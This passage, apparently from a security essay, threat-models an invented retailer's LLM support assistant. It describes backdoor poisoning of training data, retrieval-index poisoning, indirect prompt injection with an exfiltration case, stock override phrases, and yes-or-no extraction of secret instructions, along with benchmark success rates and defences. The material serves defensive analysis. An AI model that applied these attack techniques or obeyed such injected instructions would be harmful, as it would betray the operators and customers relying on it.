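| Model size | Success with a file path | Success with a planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The figures are still higher than the success rate for a single attempt. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

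The wording of the poison had a large effect. The figures above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change explaining that a certain path now requires a certain command. Imitation chat transcripts, in which a user supplies the trigger and an assistant replies with the command, reached only 3.2% with file paths as triggers on the largest model. Prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

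The two experiments together do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, so it does not establish the minimum number of documents needed. But that number seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on later training, even if it depends little on the amount of clean data.

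### Getting poison into the data and past the filters

An attacker on the open web also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances of doing this through comments on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. When they replaced these comments with poison in a simulation, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page. At that rate, placing 250 documents would mean trying about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,000 would have comments. That seems feasible for automated software, although Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites and tested only one set of filters.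 Advertisements did not work at all, because their text does not appear in the pages that the crawler saves.

They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of tokens shifted the preference by 19 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because a general preference influences ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, whereas clean examples don't affect the response to a rare trigger. Neither experiment tests this directly.

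The retailer is more exposed during fine-tuning, where its own datasets are small and outsiders supply much of the content. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs designed to teach a model with 4 billion parameters a hidden tool call. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate it. Clean data taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent, which helped to hide the backdoor but did not prevent it. The subtitle of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) claims that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

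One defence is to screen the training examples for poison. Marshall and colleagues recommended checking the data daily for unusual changes and discarding examples that make the model worse. They assumed that poisoned examples are outliers, but more recent attacks use examples designed not to be. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed more than half.

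*Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows how an attacker can use filters to prepare the poison. A model instructed to feel positive about, for example, the United Kingdom answers unrelated questions. The attacker then discards every answer that matches any of about 100 telltale patterns or that a judge model rates as at all favourable to the country. The remaining examples appear to teach concise writing but still carry the positive association. An analyst should therefore not close the tampering cell for a training set just because the team has a filter. The team can also record where each example came from and limit how many any one contributor can supply, since neither defence depends on recognising the poison.

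### The vector index

An attacker can act more quickly through a retrieval index than through a training set, because a planted passage works as soon as the system retrieves it, without any training. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, explains that the passage must appear among the results for the question and then override what the model would otherwise have answered.

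The first condition depends on how the system ranks passages. It typically compares the encoded question, q, with each encoded passage, p, by cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The similarity score is high when the two lists of numbers point in similar directions, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. It does not measure whether a passage is true.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that relies on these two conditions. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved text.) According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), the first part of each planted text is optimised for similarity to the target question, and the second part, written by a language model, states the attacker's answer as fact. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The size of the collection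 gave little protection because the planted texts only had to outrank the few texts most similar to that question.

An attacker who wants the retailer's assistant to say that a certain kettle has a ten-year guarantee could publish a page that opens with the question "How long is the guarantee on this kettle?" and then gives the false answer. If document indexing fetches the page, the passage is likely to rank high whenever a customer asks about the guarantee. The page could instead contain instructions to the model, which would make the attack indirect prompt injection.

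Later attacks need less poisoned text and hide it better. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses one text per question, and in one variant a language model rewrites that text to read like an encyclopedia entry. According to *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a newer method called Confundo trains a model to write poisoned text that still works after the system has re-ranked or paraphrased it. The attacker also does not need to know the exact question. *RevPRAG* (2024) mentions an earlier technique that adjusts a passage's wording until it resembles a set of likely queries.

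Defenders have tried several approaches. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes two well-known ones:

- TrustRAG looks for suspicious clusters among the documents and asks the language model to resolve conflicts between them and its own knowledge.
- RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one bad passage has limited influence. This works only if most of the retrieved passages are honest, which is doubtful for an obscure product that few pages mention.

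*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but left some risk. One filter based on unusual wording did poorly on technical documents, which matters for an index full of product manuals. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, both with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also caused the attacker's answer to appear in cases where it had not appeared without them. The usual measure, an overall success rate, hides these new failures because it combines them with the attacks that were stopped.

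The index is probably easier for an outsider to attack than the training set, since one well-crafted page may be enough. It is also much easier to repair. Once the retailer finds the passage, it can delete the text and block the site, and the next answer won't use it.

An attacker who copies only the numbers that encode the index's passages can still work back towards the text, because encoding is not encryption. With access to the same encoder, the attacker can guess a text, encode it, compare the result with the copied numbers and improve the guess step by step. A model trained for this purpose can do it faster. This ML-specific threat, called embedding inversion, matters most when the numbers are stored apart from the text, perhaps with an outside service. If the index also holds the passages, the attacker can simply read them. The retailer's index contains only public web pages, so disclosure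 would do little harm in either case.

That would change if the retailer indexed internal documents, such as its rules for detecting refund fraud. Only some employees may open these documents on the original file server, but the index holds copies, and the search ranks passages by similarity regardless of who is asking. Unless document indexing saves each document's permissions with its passages, and the search excludes passages the user may not read, a customer could receive text from a document he has no permission to open. This is a conventional access-control failure that does not depend on any property of the language model. The filter must run before the passages enter the prompt, because telling the model to keep them secret does not enforce the permissions.

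### The model registry

Most threats to a registry are conventional. An attacker with write access can replace the model file, and one with read access can steal the weights. Jaal and Bahsi list both threats to the registry in their healthcare system and attribute them to weak authorisation. They also list model reprogramming, in which the attacker alters the existing model so that it gives wrong or biased results. They class it as adversarial, but by the definition used here it is a conventional threat with an ML-specific effect, because effective access control prevents it.

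A model file can also be dangerous as soon as a program loads it, because some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain instructions that run on loading. Someone who replaces such a file may gain control of the inference server, including its network access and passwords. A data store has no cell for elevation of privilege, so the analyst has to record this consequence at the process that loads the file. Formats that hold only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, remove this danger but do not prevent someone from storing malicious weights.

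The harm from a stolen model file goes beyond the money spent on training. An attacker who has the weights can test unlimited inputs on his own machine, without leaving any trace in the owner's logs, until he finds ones that make the model produce wrong outputs.

Hashing and signing are the standard protections against replacement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to the holder of a secret key, so the inference server can check the signature to confirm that the key holder approved the file. A hash alone is weaker, because an attacker who can overwrite the model may also be able to overwrite a hash stored beside it. A valid signature does not show that a version is current, so an attacker could reinstall an old signed model with a known flaw unless the server also checks the version.

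More importantly, a signature gives no information about how a model was trained. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the developer used a clean training procedure, but the models were backdoored because somebody else had poisoned the corpus. The developer could have signed them in good faith, and every later signature check would have passed. To tell whether a model might be poisoned, the retailer would need a record linking each model version to its training data and base model. Even then, the record would help only if the retailer knew or suspected that some of the data was bad.

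### Logs and agent memory

In an ordinary shop system, a log might have to show that a customer cancelled an order, in case he denies it. If a language model made the cancellation, the customer may have asked for it, the model may have misinterpreted the request, or a retrieved passage may have caused the error. A transcript alone isn't enough to establish which happened. The log would also have to record the model version, the retrieved passages, each tool call and the identity under which it ran.

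More detailed logs contain more secrets. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024), of the security firm NCC Group, warns against putting passwords or API keys in the model's instructions, because a user may persuade the model to reveal them. If the system logs complete prompts, each entry also contains a copy of those secrets. Customers also enter sensitive data that nobody requested, such as card numbers. It is safest to keep passwords and keys out of prompts and to remove card numbers before prompts are logged.

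The retailer also trains on its log, so the log is an input as well as an archive. Brauchler calls poisoning that spreads to other users through the training data a "Water Table attack". He includes systems that learn from users' ratings, since an attacker can rate bad answers highly. He also notes that organisations may protect training data less strictly than the records it came from, and that an overtrained model can repeat such data word for word. The assistant's answers could therefore expose a customer's address from the log, even if nobody gained access to the log itself.

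For poisoning, the log is a weaker route than the labelling contractor, because a customer writes only their own side of the conversation, while the contractor decides which answers are correct. If the assistant needed about as many poisoned examples as the model in *SilentCall*, a customer would have to get several hundred suitable exchanges selected for training. Limiting how many conversations from one account may enter the training set would make this harder, though the limit would be less effective against someone with hundreds of accounts.

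An agent's long-term memory combines features of a log and an index. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues, plants material in such memories and in the document collections that agents consult. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that the attack often succeeds at low rates of poisoning and leaves the agent's other behaviour intact. As with an index, the owner can delete a bad entry. But the agent may already have written new notes based on it, so it helps to record each note's source.

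### The store cells of the assistant

The next table covers each of the 16 store cells of the invented assistant. Where the two readings require different controls, it lists those for the conventional reading first.

| Store | Class | Conventional reading | ML-specific reading | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | T | An intruder edits or deletes examples | A contributor supplies poisoned examples | Write access for data preparation only; source records and limits per contributor |
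| | I | An intruder copies the examples | The fine-tuned model reveals them in its answers | Access control and encryption; removal of personal data before training |
| | D | An intruder deletes the set | Indiscriminate poison makes the set useless | Backups; dated copies and a trusted test set |
| Model registry | T | An intruder replaces the file, perhaps with one that runs code | The file is intact but holds a backdoor from training | Signatures and a numbers-only format; records of training data and tests of behaviour |
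| | I | An intruder copies the weights | An attacker reproduces the model through queries | Access control; query limits at the orchestrator |
| | D | An intruder deletes the version in use | Every recent version turns out to contain poison | Backups; older versions kept with their training data |
| Vector index | T | An intruder writes passages into the index | A web site owner plants a passage that ranks high | Write access for document indexing only; approved sites |
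| | I | Search ignores the source document's permissions | A thief reconstructs text from the numbers | Permission filter before ranking; the same protection as for the text |
| | D | An intruder deletes or overfills the index | Planted passages crowd out the useful ones | Ability to rebuild the index; limits on results per site |
| Conversation log | T | An employee alters entries to hide an action | A customer writes messages meant for the next training round | Append-only storage; screening and limits per account |
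| | R | No record shows who requested a change | The record does not show whether customer, passage or model caused it | Identities and times; model version, passages and tool calls |
| | I | An intruder reads card numbers or keys | A model trained on the log repeats them | Removal of secrets before writing; a second check before training |
| | D | A flood of messages fills the disk | The flood distorts the sample used for training | Rate limits and spare capacity; sampling by account |
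| Customer records | T | An intruder changes a row | The model makes a harmful but permitted tool call | Access control; confirmation by the customer |
| | I | An intruder copies the database | The model looks up another customer's order | Encryption and access control; lookups restricted to the logged-in customer |
| | D | An intruder deletes or locks the database | The model makes endless lookups | Backups; a limit on calls per conversation |

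The ML-specific threats to the customer records differ from the rest because they come from the orchestrator, which has permission to change the records and acts on the model's output. The orchestrator is an authorised program, so the database accepts its requests as valid, and the retailer has to put the control in the orchestrator. No model learns directly from the records, and they are ordinary rows that staff can restore.

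## Data flows: inputs, retrieved text, outputs and queries that extract information

The STRIDE-per-element table assigns tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows, and the usual examples involve a third party on the route. Shostack's example of tampering is someone modifying a packet as it crosses a local network. Encryption stops the third party from reading the data, and authentication reveals changed or forged messages. Neither helps when the sender is the attacker, or when an honest sender passes on text that an attacker wrote.

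Both situations are common in machine-learning systems. According to Marshall and colleagues, many attacks on these systems begin with legitimate access to a query interface. In the invented support assistant, a customer with a valid login and an encrypted connection can send a message that overrides the retailer's instructions, or ask thousands of questions and use the answers to help copy the model. An analyst who closes the cells for the customer's questions (11) because the connection is encrypted has addressed eavesdropping but not attacks by the customer.

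### Evasion

If x is an input as a list of numbers, f the model and d the attacker's change to the input, evasion requires a d for which

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for the size of the change. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would not notice it, or that the input still serves the attacker's purpose.

A linear classifier shows why such a change is often easy to find. Suppose the retailer adds a filter for fraudulent refund requests. The filter takes three measurements of each message, all between 0 and 1, and computes a score:

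s = w · x + b, with w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.7) and b = −0.9

Suppose a filter takes three measurements of a message, computes the score s = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.7x₃ − 0.9, and flags the message if s is positive. A message with x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.7) scores 0.72 − 0.20 + 0.49 − 0.9 = 0.11, so the filter flags it. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.1 lowers the two with positive weights and raises the other. The new input, (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), scores 0.64 − 0.25 + 0.42 − 0.9 = −0.09 and gets through.

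The attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. That sum grows with the number of inputs. In a classifier with 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.5, changing every input by only 0.001 can move the score by 0.5. Image classifiers usually have many more inputs, which helps to explain why changes too small to see can alter their answers.

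Neural networks often behave almost linearly near a given input. An attacker who has the weights can compute the most effective direction in which to change that input. An attacker without them can try variations and observe the outputs, or train a substitute model and practise on it where the owner can't see. Text is harder to alter because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attackers use synonyms and misspellings, and have to keep the message readable.

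Jaal and Bahsi record evasion as tampering with the query flow, which suggests an attacker between the two programs. But a person who controls the sensor could also send altered readings over an intact connection. Marshall and colleagues give an example in which nobody touches the data. Light of a certain colour shines on a stop sign, and a self-driving car no longer recognises the sign. Jaal and Bahsi note that eavesdropping can still help the attacker, because he can train the substitute model on the queries and predictions he collects.

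Marshall and colleagues list several defences. Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data. Feature squeezing removes detail from an input and compares the model's answers before and after, because a large difference suggests manipulation. A minimum delay between queries slows an attacker who needs many attempts, but has no effect on one who practises on a substitute model.

### Direct prompt injection

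If a customer writes that the assistant should disregard its rules and reveal its instructions, the model may comply.

This resembles SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a vulnerable program runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection has a proper remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the retailer's rules and the customer's words.

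A developer can put markers around the customer's text and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes an attack harder, but the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency that unusual wording may overcome. Brauchler notes that an attack may succeed even when the program has correctly removed any imitation markers from the attacker's text. He also describes a cruder attack on systems that ignore everything beyond a maximum length. If the developer placed the safety instructions at the end of the prompt, a long enough message pushes them past the limit.

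An injection does not have to look like a command. Shostack imagines an expense system that receives a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' unusual claims than to argue with them. A filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would let the story pass because it contains none of them. David C advises against such filters because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. An attacker can also spread the injection over several messages, which defeats a filter that checks them one at a time. In July 2025, according to Blockchain News, researchers used a puzzle game to get ChatGPT to reveal protected Windows product keys.

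David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". The system's owner can make an attack less likely and less damaging, but if the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable.

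### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect injection lets an outsider attack other people's conversations. In the support assistant, it could work like this:

1. The attacker writes an instruction into a web page, perhaps in white text on a white background.
2. Document indexing fetches the page (8) and stores its passages in the vector index (9).
3. A customer asks a related question, and the search returns the attacker's passage (10).
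4. The orchestrator adds the passage to the prompt (12).
5. The model follows the instruction and produces a tool call or an answer that the attacker wants (13).
6. The orchestrator carries out the call or sends the answer to the customer (14).

The attacker needs no account with the retailer, and the customer has done nothing unusual.

Brauchler describes a real case from 2023 involving Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. A malicious document contained instructions for the model to display an image from the attacker's site and append the chat history to the image's address. Loading the image would send the history to that site. Blockchain News reported three prompt-injection vulnerabilities, discovered in January 2026, in Anthropic's official Git MCP server, which lets a language model work with code repositories. Flaws in a released product are weaker evidence than an attack on its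 users would be.

Attackers can also feed a system plain falsehoods. Brauchler mentions Reddit users who pretended to be excited about "Glorbo", an invented addition to the game World of Warcraft, until an automated news site published an article about it. The site's software worked as intended, but its source material was false. A defence that only looks for instructions in outside text would not have helped.

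### How often injections succeed

Measurements from 2026 range from 0% to about two thirds. Most of the spread seems to come from differences in models, attacks and scoring.

The best-documented figures come from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam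 Model Technical Report* (2026).

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. This holds as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but the success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of roughly 272,000 attempts, many of them exploratory, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging. An attacker who can practise on the same model and then publishes only their best text would have a success rate closer to 12.8%.

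Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The next table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are Anthropic's, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

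| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios can be broken in a few attempts and others resist nearly all of them. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 also succeeded much more often here (4.7%) than in the competition (0.5%). The Decoder describes the attacks in this benchmark as "very strong", whereas the competition's figure includes every failed experiment.

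Other companies' models were less robust in the test that Schneier on Security quotes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. The other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). If the ranking of three closely related models depends on the test, the retailer should not choose a model based on small differences. In OpenAI's tests, Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct injections. This rate is not strictly comparable with the 3.77% for indirect injections because the attacks were different, but the gap suggests that training has done more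 against hostile users than against hostile documents.

Independent benchmarks tend to find higher rates, partly because they include weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models without defences and found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports rates for models with published weights, from 24.1% for the small Qwen3-8B to 0.4% for GLM-5.2.

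Partial successes are the hardest to count. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attacks on DeepSeek's agent software, judged in two ways. The rate of complete success was between 5% and 6% under both methods, but the rate of partial compliance was 2.0% under one and 7.3% under the other.

The highest success rate was for injections in documents for industrial tasks such as procurement and customs classification. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested these, and 1,953 of 3,000 succeeded (65.1%). Injections that aimed to falsify content succeeded most often, at rates between 74% and 97% depending on the task. This is worrying for an assistant that repeats what product manuals say, because an attacker can make it give a false specification without a forbidden tool call that somebody might notice.

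### Defences against injection

Training has improved the best models. Anthropic says that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks adapted to particular defences easily got past them, although those defences had reported an attack success rate of zero. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

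Companies therefore combine several defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's, which include spotlighting (marking outside text so that the model can recognise it), a detector called Prompt Shields, and FIDES, which controls where information may flow. Spotlighting and detectors make an injection less likely to work, while FIDES uses ordinary code to enforce a limit whatever the model produces. David C thinks designers should concentrate on limits enforced by code. He cites the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

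Brauchler proposes arranging the flows so that the privileged model never receives outside text. In the support assistant, the main model would write an answer with a placeholder where the manual's advice should go. A separate model with no tools would summarise the retrieved passages, and the orchestrator's code would insert the summary into the finished answer. An instruction hidden in a passage could still spoil the summary, but it could not trigger a refund. The drawback is that the main model cannot reason about the passages, so it could not, for example, use the manufacturer's return rules to decide whether this customer's kettle qualifies.

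### What attackers learn from answers

Shostack's textbook definition of information disclosure, as reproduced in a chart from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, does not mention an eavesdropper. If the assistant sends a customer something he should not know, the information is disclosed when he receives the answer. Encrypting the answer only keeps other people from seeing it.

Suppose the refund filter returned its exact score. An attacker who could set the measurements directly would submit (0, 0, 0) and receive −0.9, which is b. Submitting (1, 0, 0) would return −0.1, so the first weight is 0.8. Two more queries would give him the remaining weights and complete the **model extraction**. Copying a linear model with n inputs exactly takes n + 1 queries. If the model instead returns a probability p, calculated with the common logistic formula, he first recovers the score as ln(p / (1 −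 p)). Marshall and colleagues call this equation solving and recommend rounding the numbers that a model returns. Rounding makes the copy less exact, and a filter that answers only "flagged" or "not flagged" forces the attacker to make many more queries.

An attacker can collect a large language model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Brauchler says that developers have widely used output from GPT-4 in this way. The imitation is usually less capable than the original. Recovering the actual weights is harder, and nobody can solve for billions of them one at a time, but ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* reports that a team extracted part of a production OpenAI model for about $20 in queries. That figure gives little idea of what extracting a whole model would cost.

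**Membership inference** relies on models' tendency to be more confident about records they were trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker submits a record once and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes more work and typically involves substitute models whose training data the attacker knows.

A guess can be better than chance and still be of little use. Suppose, for illustration, that the method correctly flags 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, and that one customer in a hundred is in the training data. Of 10,000 customers, it would flag 60 members and 990 non-members, so less than 6% of flagged customers would be members. The threat is more serious when the attacker already has a short list of likely members, or when the model has memorised unusual records. Marshall and colleagues recommend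 differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. They class membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue, but include it in their guidance because the two fields overlap.

**Model inversion** reconstructs private features of the training data. The attacker starts with any input and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's confidence in a chosen class, such as one person's name in a face-recognition system. The result can resemble that person's face. A crude search that tests one pixel at a time needs about 10,000 queries for each round of adjustments to a 100-by-100-pixel image, so query limits are useful. More efficient searches need fewer queries. An attack on a language model may be more direct, because the model can repeat memorised text when prompted.

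In Nagaraja and Bahsi's example, an attacker asks a healthcare assistant for a patient record "similar to" that of a named person with epilepsy. They list this as information disclosure on the flow from the user to the web application. That flow carries the question, but the patient's data leaves in the answer, so a control such as removing personal details would have to act on the answer.

An attacker can sometimes extract secret text even from a service that hides most of the model's answer. Brauchler imagines a service that accepts a joke and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker can submit text that tells the model to answer "funny" if the first letter of its secret instructions falls between A and M. By halving the range each time, the attacker needs at most five queries per letter, or 50 for a ten-letter password. Language models sometimes answer wrongly, so in practice the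 attacker would repeat the questions. If each reply were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, the majority of three replies would be right about 97% of the time.

### Unsafe use of outputs

Programs that receive a model's output often trust it because it comes from inside the system, even though an outsider may have influenced every word of it. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a patient portal that inserts the model's answers into a web page without checking them. If an attacker gets the model to include a script in an answer, the script runs in the browser of anyone who views the page. This attack is known as cross-site scripting. The well-known remedy is to display the model's output as plain text or strip out anything that could run.

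The damage can be smaller. In Brauchler's example, a program writes the model's output into a comma-separated table. One extra comma in an answer shifts every later value in the row by a column, and the next program reads a price as a quantity.

Links and images need particular care because a browser may load them automatically, as in the Bard case. Blockchain News reports that when OpenAI checks an outgoing link, the user sees exactly which information it would transmit and must confirm it, or the software blocks the request. The retailer could go further and allow only images from its own servers. The orchestrator should also treat each tool call from inference (13) as untrusted input and check it for a known command, an order number in the right format and a permitted value.

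### Spoofing and elevation of privilege at flows

Indirect injection seems to contradict the table, which gives flows neither spoofing nor elevation of privilege. A website's owner has no right to change a customer's order, but a sentence he writes on the site, carried in the retrieved passages (10), may lead the orchestrator to change it. The same sentence may be written to look like a notice from the retailer's management. Authenticating the website would confirm only where the page came from.

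The table has a place for these threats. The misuse of privileges happens in the orchestrator, which is a process and so has a cell for elevation of privilege. But an analyst may fill in that cell with coding errors in the orchestrator and close the tampering cells of the flows because the connections are encrypted. The hidden instruction passes through six flows (8, 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14) from the web page to the customer's answer, and the analyst could declare all six safe.

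Adding spoofing and elevation of privilege to every flow would create 34 more cells in the assistant's diagram, most of them pointless. It takes less work for the analyst to write beside each flow who can influence its content, as well as who sends it. For example, the index sends the retrieved passages, but any website owner may have written them. For each process that can take actions, the analyst would then ask what the least trusted of those authors could make it do.

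The next table does this for the six flows of the invented assistant that carry questions, documents and answers.

| Flow | Class | Conventional reading | ML-specific reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's question (11) | T | Somebody on the route alters the question | The customer words it to evade a filter or override the instructions |
| | I | Somebody on the route reads it | None here; a probing question takes effect in the answer |
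| | D | A flood of requests blocks other customers | A few questions that demand very long answers use up the server's time |
| Web pages (8) | T | Somebody on the route alters a page | The owner of the site writes an instruction into it |
| | I | An observer sees which pages the retailer fetches | None; the pages are public |
| | D | The site is down or blocks the retailer | A page tells the model to refuse questions about a product |
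| Retrieved passages (10) | T | An intruder in the network alters them | A genuine passage contains a hidden instruction |
| | I | An intruder reads them | The customer gets the model to repeat them word for word |
| | D | The connection to the index fails | Long, useless passages leave no room for good ones |
| Prompt (12) | T | An intruder changes the retailer's instructions | Text from outside overrides the instructions |
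| | I | An intruder reads account data in the prompt | The customer draws out the instructions with yes-or-no questions |
| | D | The connection to inference fails | Outside text makes the prompt too long to process |
| Completion (13) | T | An intruder alters a tool call | The model produces a valid tool call that the attacker wanted |
| | I | An intruder reads the completion | Exact probabilities, if passed on, help somebody copy the model |
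| | D | The completion is lost on the way | Malformed output crashes the orchestrator |
| Answer (14) | T | Somebody on the route alters the answer | The model states the attacker's falsehood or includes a script |
| | I | Somebody on the route reads it | The answer reveals training data or helps somebody copy the model |
| | D | Somebody blocks the answer | An injection makes the model refuse to help |

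Encryption, authentication, spare capacity and limits on requests cover nearly everything in the conventional column. The threats in the other column need measures specific to each flow, and many of them are the same attack listed at different points. For example, one hidden instruction could appear under tampering in five of the six flows.

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept some repetition of this kind. They list prompt injection at both the flow from the user and the language model, because security engineers can filter the flow while data scientists train the model to resist the attack, and the two groups often work separately. Listing the threat twice helps with assigning work, but it inflates any count of threats. The retailer could record the attack once, at the flow where the outsider's text enters, and note beside it each later point where a control could stop it.

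## Processes: preparing data, training, inference and tool use

All six threat classes apply to a process, and in a machine-learning system the harm can outlast the process. A training job finishes within hours, but if an attacker tampers with it, the model it produces may serve customers for months. By contrast, restarting a tampered web server from a clean copy usually ends the attack.

The next table lists one threat for each of the invented support assistant's 30 process cells and marks ML-specific threats with an asterisk.

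| | Data preparation | Fine-tuning | Document indexing | Inference | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Somebody submits labels in the contractor's name | A false training job writes to the registry | A false indexer submits passages | A false server collects prompts | A false orchestrator requests account data |
| T | The contractor's false labels pass as correct* | Somebody alters the code or settings | Hidden text on a page becomes a passage* | An injection overrides the retailer's instructions* | Somebody edits the standing instructions |
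| R | No record links an example to its labeller | No record shows who started a run | No record shows when a passage arrived | No record shows which version answered | The records name the orchestrator, not the customer |
| I | Card numbers remain in the examples | The new model memorises addresses* | The indexer copies an internal page | A shared cache reveals another customer's text | The model requests another customer's order* |
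| D | A malformed file stops the job | A wrong setting wastes days of computing | An endless web site occupies the indexer | Very long answers use up the server* | A chain of tool calls never ends* |
| E | A crafted file exploits the program that reads it | A base-model file runs code on loading | A crafted page exploits the program that reads it | A request exploits the serving software | An outsider's text directs the orchestrator's privileges* |

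### Preparing the data

Data preparation determines which answers the model will learn to treat as correct. If a dishonest labeller approves conversations in which the assistant grants refunds without proof of purchase, the files will still pass a format check.

A common safeguard is to have several people label each example and take the majority label. Suppose three of a contractor's ten labellers collude. With one labeller per example, they decide 30% of the labels. With three labellers chosen at random, they have a majority in 22 of the 120 possible combinations, or 18%. Voting gives no protection if the contractor is dishonest, because it employs all ten labellers.

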